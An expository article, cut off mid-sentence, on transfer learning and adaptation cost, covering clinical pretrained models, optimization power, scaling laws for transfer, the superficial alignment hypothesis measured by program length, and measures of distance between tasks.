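# Task similarity, transferability and negative transfer: what it costs to redirect a pretrained model

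## Pretrained models, adaptation and the idea of target-neutral capacity

Transfer learning means training a machine learning model on one task and using the result as the starting point for another. Researchers call the first task the source task and the second the target task. Most language and vision systems are now built this way. A developer trains a large model once on a very large body of data (pretraining), and other people adapt this pretrained model to particular uses with far less data. How much less depends on the target task. Researchers have tried to measure how far apart two tasks are, to predict whether a transfer will work before attempting it, and to detect negative transfer, in which starting from a pretrained model gives a worse result than starting without pretraining. Their measurements also bear on the theoretical question of whether a system's ability to get results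 is separate from the particular results it aims at.

### Source task and target task

Much of the literature uses definitions from Pan and Yang (2009), which *A Universal Parent Model for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Transfer* (2019) restates. A domain is a feature space (the kind of input the model receives) and a probability distribution over it (which inputs turn up and how often). A task is a label space (the possible answers) and a function from inputs to answers, which the model must learn from data. Transfer learning uses what a model learned in a source domain and task to improve its learning of the target function, where the domains, the tasks, or both differ. The definition does not limit how large the difference can be.

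In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a text model called NYUTron for NYU Langone, a group of hospitals in New York. They pretrained it on 7.25 million clinical notes about 387,144 patients, roughly 4.1 billion words. They hid 15% of the words and trained a network of 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) to fill the gaps. The hidden words served as the answers, so nobody had to label the notes.

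One of their target tasks was to classify discharge notes by whether the patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. The label space for this task has two members, whereas the label space for the gap-filling task was a whole vocabulary. The domain also narrowed from hospital notes of every kind to discharge notes.

### Fine-tuning and the from-scratch baseline

Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained weights on the target task. For example, the model reads a discharge note and estimates the patient's probability of readmission. The training program compares this estimate with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process over many notes. Jiang and colleagues pretrained NYUTron on 24 graphics processors for three weeks, or roughly 12,000 processor-hours. Each fine-tuning run took six hours on 8 processors, or 48 processor-hours.

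Researchers usually measure what pretraining contributed by comparing the pretrained model with a from-scratch baseline, which is the same architecture trained only on the target task, starting from random weights. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison for NYUTron. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted above a randomly chosen patient who was not, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUC of around 75%, while the randomly initialised network needed about 100,000. These are medians over five runs, at one AUC threshold on one task, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to noise. Most of the labelled notes had also appeared in the pretraining text, without their labels, but the test notes had not, because they date from the second half of 2021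 and the pretraining text stops in May 2020.

A tenfold saving in labels could mean that pretraining only helps a model reach the same performance sooner. *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation* (2020) called it an open debate whether fine-tuning also improves the final result. Much of the same team has now given a partial answer for hospital notes. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a larger family of models, Lang1, on a mixture of clinical and web text and fine-tuned them on up to 362,259 labelled discharge notes. Even with all those notes, starting from pretrained weights beat starting from random weights by 4.71% in AUC. This result doesn't show whether the gap would close with ten times more notes, though few hospitals have that many.

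The Lang1 experiments also show that pretraining made the target tasks easier to learn without teaching the models to do them. The team tested the models on five hospital prediction tasks throughout pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Scores stayed near or below chance, while reading comprehension improved steadily.

### Frozen features and a small readout

One can also adapt a pretrained model without changing its weights, which leaves far fewer parameters to train. The network turns each note into a list of numbers, called features. These serve as fixed inputs to a small classifier, called a readout, which is the only part trained. *Enhancing Transfer Learning with Flexible Nonparametric Posterior Sampling* (2024) defines linear probing as the case where the readout is a single linear layer. If the network produces 768 features for each note, a common width, a linear readout for two classes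 has 2 × 768 weights and 2 offsets, or 1,538 parameters, whereas full fine-tuning of a model like NYUTron would adjust about 109 million.

A readout can only use what the frozen features already express. *exKidneyBERT*, which presents a language model for kidney transplant pathology reports, compares readouts on frozen features with full fine-tuning. The task was to detect one type of rejection in 242 reports of rejected transplants, starting from Clinical BERT, a model pretrained on medical text. With the weights frozen, a logistic regression readout had an accuracy of 0.78 and found only 23% of the positive cases, while a small neural readout had an accuracy of 0.88. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 0.92.

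The last step is less impressive than it looks, since four points of accuracy on at most 242 reports is ten reports or fewer. The large gap between the two frozen versions is also odd, because the paper describes the neural readout as linear, and logistic regression is linear too. The gap presumably comes from how the team trained the readouts, so a poor readout score is weak evidence that the features lack the information. Still, how hard it is to adapt a pretrained model to a given target can depend on how much of the model one is willing to change.

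### Measuring how well a system hits a target

The comparisons above all use targets that a researcher has chosen. To ask whether a system has an ability that is independent of its target, we need a measure that works for any target. In two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and risks of artificial intelligence, proposed such a measure, which he called optimization power.

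The recipe needs a set of possible outcomes, a way to measure the size of parts of that set (for a finite set, counting will do), and a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best. Take the outcome that the system in fact brought about. Count all outcomes that rank at least as high, including the outcome itself. Divide by the number of all outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better. Then take minus the logarithm to base 2:

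optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

The result is in bits. One chance in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and 20 bits correspond to about one chance in a million.

Suppose a system has to label each of ten discharge notes "returns" or "does not return", and that more correct labels are better. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them.

| Correct labels | Labellings at least as good | Optimization power |
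|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The scale in bits is steep near the top, and it depends on how one measures the set of outcomes. In a 2022 trial of NYUTron, 11% of discharged patients returned within 30 days. If exactly one of the ten patients returns, a rule that always answers "does not return" gets nine right and earns 6.5 bits without reading the notes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, allows for this by starting from a default distribution, the outcomes one would expect if the system did nothing. If the default labels each note "returns" with a probability of 11%, the same rule earns only about 1.4 bits, so a score in bits is hard to interpret unless the default is stated.

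Bits of optimization power also don't measure difficulty. A commenter named Toby, replying to *Measuring Optimization Power*, compared two goals for a string of 10 million bits: that all the bits be the same, and that the string, played as an MP3 file, be a nice-sounding song. Only two strings meet the first goal, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so the second goal scores lower, even though it is hard and a few lines of code achieve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first goal looks easy only to a mind that sees the short program at once. The uniform string is the harder target for someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes. Optimization power measures how small the target was, not the effort spent hitting it, so Yudkowsky defined intelligence separately as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which counts the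 resources used against the result.

### Any preference will do

The recipe allows any preference. If we reverse the ranking for the ten notes, so that ten wrong labels is the best outcome, the perfectly sorted set scores 0 bits instead of 10. We could also rank the labellings by how well they predict which insurance claims the insurer will refuse, another of NYUTron's target tasks. There are still 1,024 possible labellings and one of them is best, so the formula works as before.

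This freedom to choose the preference can make a score uninformative. If a coin is flipped 30 times, some preference ranks the resulting sequence first, and relative to that preference the coin exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and required that attributing a goal and a degree of power to a system shorten the description of what it does next, which it doesn't for the coin. A score is therefore informative only when the preference is fixed before the outcome or predicts new outcomes.

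We can compute a score for every preference, but it is an empirical question whether a given system would score the same whichever preference it had. A system has a target-neutral capacity if its ability to achieve an outcome is equally great whichever outcome it aims at. A sorter with this capacity would do as well at refused claims as at readmissions, and would be as good at giving wrong labels as right ones.

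A fair test of the claim compares targets that are equally small, meaning that the same fraction of outcomes satisfies each one. A system can score at most one bit on a target that half of all outcomes satisfy, however capable it is. The resources also have to be equal, and the available information has to determine the target, since no system can recover coin flips that nobody recorded.

The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal, and its strong form is the closest published idea to target-neutral capacity. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states the strong form as the claim that an intelligent agent pursuing some goal involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. For example, if an alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a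 great many. The thesis concerns which agents can exist, and does not address what it takes to redirect a particular system that past training has already shaped.

### Why the price of adaptation matters

Pretrained models are useful here because a researcher can change their target and measure what the change requires. An observer has to infer an animal's or a person's preference from behaviour, and the coin example shows how wrong that inference can be. With a model, the researcher sets the target in advance, as a set of labels or a reward. The researcher can also start from the same saved weights for each new target and record the adaptation cost, meaning the number of examples, amount of computing, number of changed parameters or bits of information needed to reach a stated level of performance. The adaptation is a redirection when the new target is a different goal, which may require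 the same skills. Teaching the note sorter to give wrong labels on purpose would be a pure case.

A pretrained model's raw performance on different targets is weak evidence of which ones it suits better. After fine-tuning, NYUTron's AUC was 94.9% for deaths in hospital and 78.7% for length of stay, but notes written at admission may simply contain more information about who will die than about who will stay a fifth day. The from-scratch baseline helps to separate the two explanations, because a randomly initialised network will also struggle with a target that is hard in itself. The benefit of pretraining is the difference between the training the pretrained model needs and the training the baseline needs.

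That difference depends on the pretraining data. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned models pretrained on web pages, Wikipedia and biomedical text, without clinical notes, and reported that these performed much like the randomly initialised network. A model pretrained on clinical text from the University of Florida did worse than NYUTron at 1,000 labelled examples but caught up as the examples increased. In this case, models pretrained on data further from the target did worse, especially when labels were few. A handful of models on one task is too little evidence to tell whether adaptation gets harder gradually or steeply as targets lie further from the pretraining data.

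## Adaptation cost: examples, compute, parameters and bits

Researchers measure the cost of adapting a pretrained model in examples, compute, parameters or bits. The simplest measure is the number of examples from the target task, such as labelled notes or solved problems, used in training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, commonly estimated for language models as six per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The parameter count includes only parameters that the training changes or adds. Bits measure the length of everything added to the original model to get the result. Each count holds only for a stated level of performance. For example, NYUTron would have needed a different number of labelled notes to reach a different AUC.

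The ranking of two tasks by adaptation cost can depend on the unit. Suppose a hospital adapts a model of NYUTron's size to two tasks, sorting 1,500-token discharge notes and sorting 30-token patient messages, and stops each time at 90% accuracy.

| | Discharge notes | Patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for 90% accuracy | 200 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Operations for one pass through the data | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ |
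| Parameters changed (full fine-tuning) | 109 million | 109 million |

Adapting the model to the messages takes five times as many examples as adapting it to the notes, but a tenth as much compute. Both tasks require the same number of parameters. The messages are therefore harder to adapt to if the hospital is short of doctors to label data, but the notes are harder if it is short of processors.

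The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained language models of 150 million parameters on web text and on 4 million tokens from one of three targets: mathematics, code or instruction following. They measured each method by how much target data a fixed reference method would have needed to reach the same loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token). Compared with standard fine-tuning, mixing in fresh web text multiplied this effective amount of target data by 1.09 for code, and by more for the other two targets. Running pretraining and target training on one continuous schedule, in which the learning rate falls only at the end, gave a larger gain, multiplying it by 2.77 for instruction following and 9.92 for code. Code was the target furthest from the web text, so some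 of the extra data that a distant target appears to need is due to the standard fine-tuning method.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much target data pretraining is worth. They pretrained language models on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned them to predict Python code from public GitHub repositories. They also trained models of the same sizes from scratch on Python alone. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. This amount, minus the Python used in fine-tuning, is the effective data transferred. A model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, performed like a from-scratch model trained on roughly 1,000 times as much.

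The team found that a simple formula fitted the results when Python was scarce:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the number of characters used in fine-tuning and N the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and positions. Fitting the formula to the text-to-Python experiments gives k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. With 40 million parameters, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data, so the fit for this model is good only to within a factor of about two.

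Because α is small, ten times more Python raises D_T only 1.5-fold, so the benefit of pretraining shrinks relative to the amount of Python as that amount grows. A model ten times larger raises D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times more Python would. Models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python stopped improving as model size increased, whereas pretrained models kept improving.

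Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python already in the web text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The team added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray code had explained the original result, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. However, this also means that Python mixed into pretraining counted for more than its actual amount, so a smaller amount of stray code could still have contributed.

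Hernandez and colleagues noted that they had tested the formula on only one target, Python, and one type of network, the transformer, with training settings tuned for text. The formula also holds only in what they called the low-data regime, which means less than a tenth of the Python data needed to bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss. With much more data than that, their small pretrained models did worse than those trained from scratch, a form of negative transfer that they named ossification.

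### What later work changed

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pointed out that the formula came from a single target and left out the amount of pretraining. He used a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models:

loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

In this formula p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The exponents do not correspond to those of Hernandez and colleagues. G, the transfer gap, is the part of the dependence on fine-tuning data that remains even after unlimited pretraining. Barnett fitted the formula to 750 fine-tuning runs on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia of a fictional world. The amount of target data that longer pretraining can replace therefore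 depends heavily on the target. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why more pretraining data reduces the number of target examples needed.

Pretraining for longer can also make adaptation worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it was the better model before fine-tuning. The two versions came from different points in one training run, so their learning rates also differed. The team removed this confound in smaller models and still found that the longer a model had trained, the more a given change to its weights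 damaged it. They did not see the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens. Barnett's formula can't represent this effect because more pretraining always lowers the loss in it.

Later studies also disagree about model size. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) refitted the formula of Hernandez and colleagues to models of heart recordings, on six target tasks. The exponent on model size was negative every time, so smaller models saved relatively more data. The exponent on fine-tuning data ranged from 1.78 to 2.59 on three tasks with diagnostic standards similar to those of the pretraining labels, and was 0.42 on the more distant task of detecting structural heart disease. Hernandez and colleagues had taken a small data exponent to mean that source and target were close, so the two papers interpret it in opposite ways. An exponent above 1 also means that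 the relative saving grows as data are added, which cannot continue indefinitely.

These heart models were pretrained on human labels, and the study found that such models overfitted above about 10 million parameters. This may explain the negative exponent, since enlarging a model that already overfits its pretraining data adds little that transfers. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that, for models of particle-physics data, the benefit of pretraining over training from scratch increased with model size. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of text search, estimated that using fine-tuning compute on a larger pretrained model was about 1.46 times as efficient as using it on more target data. Larger size therefore usually helps, but the 2021 exponents don't apply to other kinds of model.

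The concept of effective data has lasted better than the formula. Kotha and Liang's comparison of training methods uses a version of it, and *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to choose how much of each kind of data to put in a fine-tuning set. But effective data only covers adaptation by training on data. To compare fine-tuning with a prompt or a small set of added weights, we need a unit that applies to all three.

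### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained language model into a strong instruction follower. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. Supporters have since cited models adapted by changing less than 1% of their parameters, and models that follow instructions when given only a well-designed prompt.

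These findings are measured in different units, and the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems by expressing every form of adaptation as a computer program and measuring the program's length.

### Task complexity

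They define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the distribution. With T for the task, δ for the required score and θ for the weights of a pretrained model, they define three quantities:

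- C(T_δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T. They call this the task complexity.
- C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when the program can also use the weights θ.
- I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task at that score.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without any model would presumably be very long, because it would have to parse English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. With a good language model, the program might need only a short prompt. The difference between the two lengths is what the model contributes. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that C(T_δ) is high and C(T_δ | θ) is low for many tasks of practical interest.

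Program length, in bits, measures how much one has to add to a model to hit a target, whereas the bits of optimization power measure how small the target is. Reversing a fine-tuned readmission sorter, so that it ranks patients in exactly the wrong order, takes one extra line of code and therefore very few bits. Getting the same reversal by fine-tuning on wrong labels would still take labelled notes and compute. A redirection takes few bits whenever the new goal has a short description in terms of what the model already does.

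Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. But the length of any working program is an upper bound on the shortest length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that score well and reported their lengths as upper bounds on C(T_δ | θ).

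They could not do the same for C(T_δ), because finding a short program for word problems without a pretrained model is too hard, so they did not estimate I(T_δ; θ). Even an upper bound on C(T_δ) would not have been enough, since subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference. Hernandez and colleagues could compare a pretrained model with a from-scratch baseline in characters of Python, but in bits we have a figure only for the pretrained model. The closest baseline is a run with randomly initialised weights, where the best score on school mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model was 1.1%.

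### Turning adaptation into a program

Every program is a Python script plus the data it needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count both but leave out standard software libraries, which they treat as part of the computer. Choosing a different computer would change every complexity by at most a fixed constant. That constant is harmless for programs of several gigabytes but could matter a lot for programs of a few thousand bits.

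A program that adapts a model with examples contains the examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering any questions. The team compresses the examples with the model, so a token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Text like the pretraining data takes few bits to store, so a distant target can lengthen the program because it may need more examples and each example may take more bits.

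An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The best-known kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest version has 8,192 weights instead of 16.8 million and takes 131,072 bits at 16 bits per weight. The program stores the adapter but not the examples used to train it. The team also tried a variant that learns how many weights to use and how precisely to store them.

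When the model is adapted by prompting, the program stores a compressed prompt, decodes it and places it before each question. The prompt contains a few solved examples and sometimes a description of the task. The script for this method takes 3,704 bits.

The length measures only the finished program, not the work of finding it. An adapter of a few hundred kilobytes may come from training on hundreds of thousands of examples, none of which add to its length.

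### How short the programs were

The team tested three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 in two sizes (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as "use only lowercase". Before adaptation, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K problems.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
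|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits | 68.5% |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and Olmo3 7B scored 22.63 without adaptation.

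Most of the shortest programs were prompts. If the program in the first row was too, all but about 650 of its 4,358 bits are script. That is too few bits to teach arithmetic, so the ability to solve most of these problems must already have been in the weights. This is good evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis at that score. Getting from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times longer, and no program the team tried scored much higher.

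SmolLM3's score stopped rising at a program length of 50 billion bits, which is probably a loose upper bound on the number of bits needed to adapt the model. That is almost exactly what it takes to store all 3 billion of the model's weights at 16 bits each, so the program was presumably a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the whole mathematics training set at about 30 million bits. A program that stored the training set and repeated the fine-tuning would be over a thousand times shorter, provided it could reproduce the run.

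The rows for Olmo3 7B also show that the ranking of two tasks can depend on the unit. The longest programs on the team's curves were always adapters trained on the full training sets, which had 395,000 examples for mathematics and 37,000 for rule following. At the model's best score on each task, mathematics used about ten times more examples, while rule following needed a program five times longer. However, fewer examples than the team used might have been enough.

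### After post-training

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which includes instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on rule following. The post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, whereas the pretrained Olmo3 7B had needed 5 million bits for its best mathematics score and 25 million for its best rule-following score.

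The post-training data for both models included training data for these two tasks, which could partly explain the effect, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. As a check, they ran the same comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they plot those results without discussing them. Post-training also uses a lot of data. SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes, so the programs can be short partly because the developers had already done most of the adaptation.

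### What the critics found

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on increasing numbers of examples. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning, answer style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, but task performance kept rising with more data. The three concluded that the hypothesis describes style better than ability. Lambert raised a similar objection in 2025.

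Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that adaptation cost is only defined at a given score. The cost can be low for a good score and high for the best possible one, and the first two rows of the table fit this description. This reconciles the two sets of findings, but it also weakens the hypothesis. The authors say there is no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high a score, to count, so they leave both open. Without those thresholds, the hypothesis can't be tested as a yes-or-no claim. Each task and model instead has a curve of cost against performance.

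Chen and colleagues made a different objection in 2025. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can do when only its final layer is retrained, and found that this was not enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the method and found that it gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. Its failure therefore shows that retraining the final layer is a poor way to adapt a model, not that adaptation needs a lot of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a related point about work that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, which for SmolLM3 would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the mathematics training set.

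### Familiar targets

The main experiments all used targets that are common in pretraining text, since the web contains many worked school problems, French translations of English sentences, and instructions followed by answers. A short program for these tasks shows that a model needs little adaptation to do what its training data already contained many examples of. It doesn't show how much adaptation an unfamiliar target would need.

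The theory guarantees that, for any model and any program length, some task needs a longer program even with access to the model. Task complexity has no upper limit, and a model can reduce it by at most the compressed size of its weights plus a small constant, because a program without access to the model could always include a copy of the weights. Reproducing a table of random answers much longer than the weights is one such task, but it has no practical use. Testing whether useful tasks can also need long programs requires tasks that are rare in the pretraining text, and therefore a way to measure how far a task is from that text.

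## Distance between tasks: definitions and hard cases

A target task can be far from the pretraining task in two ways. The inputs can differ, as when a model pretrained on photographs has to find fractures in X-rays. Or the inputs can stay the same while the question about them changes, as when a model trained to name the objects in photographs has to estimate how far away they are. Researchers can measure the first kind, input distance, without labels because it compares only the inputs. Measuring the second kind, task distance, normally takes labels from both tasks because it compares the answers they require.

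Researchers have often used a distance between two sets of inputs as a distance between tasks. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020) argues that the two are different. Calculating its measure requires training a model from the source to the target several times, which takes more computation than the transfer itself.

### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how well a classifier trained only on the source will do on the target. In their example, a spam filter learns from the email of one group of people and then has to work for a new user. Each side has a distribution of emails and a rule that decides which of them are spam. Their first result is:

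target error ≤ source error + d₁ + disagreement between the two rules

Here d₁ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of emails. It measures input distance, and the last term measures task distance. However, nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution, and d₁ also counts differences that would never affect the classifiers in use. The team therefore fixed a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and proved a second bound for every classifier h in H:

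ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + 4√((2d log 2m′ + log(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of target and source inputs that h gets wrong.
- d_HΔH is the input distance. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some inputs. Take the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between source and target, and double that difference.
- The square-root term allows for estimating the input distance from m′ unlabelled inputs on each side. The d inside it is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.
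- λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the one classifier in H that does best on both together.

A domain classifier, trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, estimates the input distance. For this bound, the classifier has to come from a somewhat larger class than H. If the best such classifier mislabels a fraction e of an equal mixture of source and target inputs, the distance is 2(1 − 2e). An error of 40% gives a distance of 0.4, which adds 0.2 to the bound. Photographs and X-rays are so easy to tell apart that e is about 0, and the distance then adds about 1. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound is trivially true for such a pair and can't be used to rank very distant targets.

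The square-root term is also large. A linear readout on 768 features has a VC dimension of 769. With a million unlabelled notes from each side and δ = 0.1, the term is about 0.6, which is higher than the error rate of a coin flip. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what target error depends on than for predicting that error.

Task distance is measured by λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the two tasks, which we cannot estimate from unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small in the cases they cared about, because people mostly agree on what spam is. Suppose we reverse the target of the readmission sorter, so that it has to give wrong labels. The notes are the same, so the input distance is 0. But every classifier is right on one task exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and λ is 1. That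 value is correct for the question Ben-David and colleagues asked, which was how well a classifier does before anyone adapts it. They also show that once a learner trains on labelled target data as well, the effect of the distance shrinks in proportion to the weight left on the source data.

### Optimal transport dataset distance

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, wanted a distance that takes labels into account, requires no training, and works when the two tasks have no labels in common. Optimal transport treats each example in a dataset as a small amount of mass. The distance between two datasets is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of mass moved times the distance it moves.

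To apply this to labelled data, one needs the cost of moving an example x with label y to an example x′ with label y′. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi define it as:

cost = (d(x, x′)^p + W(α_y, α_y′)^p)^(1/p)

The first part is the distance between the inputs. The second part represents each label y by α_y, the collection of inputs with that label, and W is the optimal transport distance between two such collections. We can therefore compare the label "cat" in one dataset with the label "7" in another by comparing the pictures of cats with the pictures of sevens. The number p is at least 1 and is usually 2.

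The exact calculation is impractical because its worst-case running time grows faster than the fifth power of the number of examples. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi replace each collection α_y with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance. The running time then grows as about the square of the number of examples, and the result never exceeds the exact distance. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the calculation further by comparing distributions through one-dimensional projections.

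The two researchers tested the distance on five sets of small black-and-white images: two of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), one of letters, one of Japanese characters and one of clothes. For each pair, they trained a small network on the source, froze its early layers, fine-tuned the rest on the target, and compared its error with that of a network trained on the target alone. The closer the datasets, the more the transfer helped. The letters were the closest dataset to MNIST and the best source for it, although a comparison of label names would have picked USPS.

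Optimal transport dataset distance is a mathematical metric, so it is the same in both directions. By design, it does not depend on the loss function or the type of model. Computed on raw pixels, the distance between a dataset and a copy with inverted colours would be large, even if the inversion mattered little to a network.

### Task2Vec

*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes a task by how much each part of a fixed network matters for it. The network, called the probe, is a 34-layer image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each new task, the researchers retrain only the last layer, then estimate how much a slight change in each of the other weights would change the predictions. This sensitivity is the weight's Fisher information. Averaging it over the weights of each filter (a small pattern detector) gives one number per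 filter, and the list of these numbers represents the task. A filter that responds to fur, for example, would score high for telling dog breeds apart and low for telling cars from trucks.

Task2Vec represents each task as a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the number of classes, so any two tasks can be compared. The paper calculates these lists for 1,460 tasks. One group of tasks used the same fashion photographs and differed only in the attribute to be predicted, such as the colour, style or material of the clothes. Representing each of these tasks by its average input features put them all in one cluster, while Task2Vec kept them apart and put "jeans", "denim" and "ripped" near each other. This is direct evidence that input distance can miss differences between tasks.

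The team also defined an asymmetric version, because a model pretrained on a complex, general task often transfers better than one pretrained on a similar but simple task:

d_asym(a → b) = d_sym(a, b) − 0.15 · d_sym(a, trivial task)

The subtracted term is larger for more complex sources. To test both versions, the team used them to choose a pretrained feature extractor for each of 50 species classification tasks. The best possible choices gave an average error of 31.24%. Relative to this, choosing at random raised the error by 60%, and always using the general ImageNet model raised it by 30%. Choosing the closest source by the symmetric distance was worse than always using the ImageNet model, raising the error by 43%, while the asymmetric version raised it by only 10%. With an older type of network as the probe, the asymmetric version raised the error by 38% instead of 10%.

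Other work confirms that direction matters. In a controlled experiment on artificial data, *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets* (2021) found that transferring from a hard task to an easy one gave a gain of more than 10%, compared with about 5% in the other direction. *BrainTaskonomy* (2026) measured transfer among 15 tasks on brain scans and found that reversing the direction generally changed the result.

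### Distance as missing information

Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, build asymmetry into the definition. They treat a task as a finite set of inputs with class labels. A solution is a rule p that gives each possible label a probability for a given input. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, which is the same kind of quantity as the task complexity of Vergara-Browne and colleagues. The complexity of a dataset D is:

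C(D) = min over p of [L(p) + K(p)]

L(p) is the number of bits needed to record the labels after compressing them with p. A longer rule is worth having only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs. Multiplying K(p) by a number β makes long rules more or less expensive. Among the rules that reach the minimum, the simplest ones contain the structure of the task and nothing else. The distance from one task to another is:

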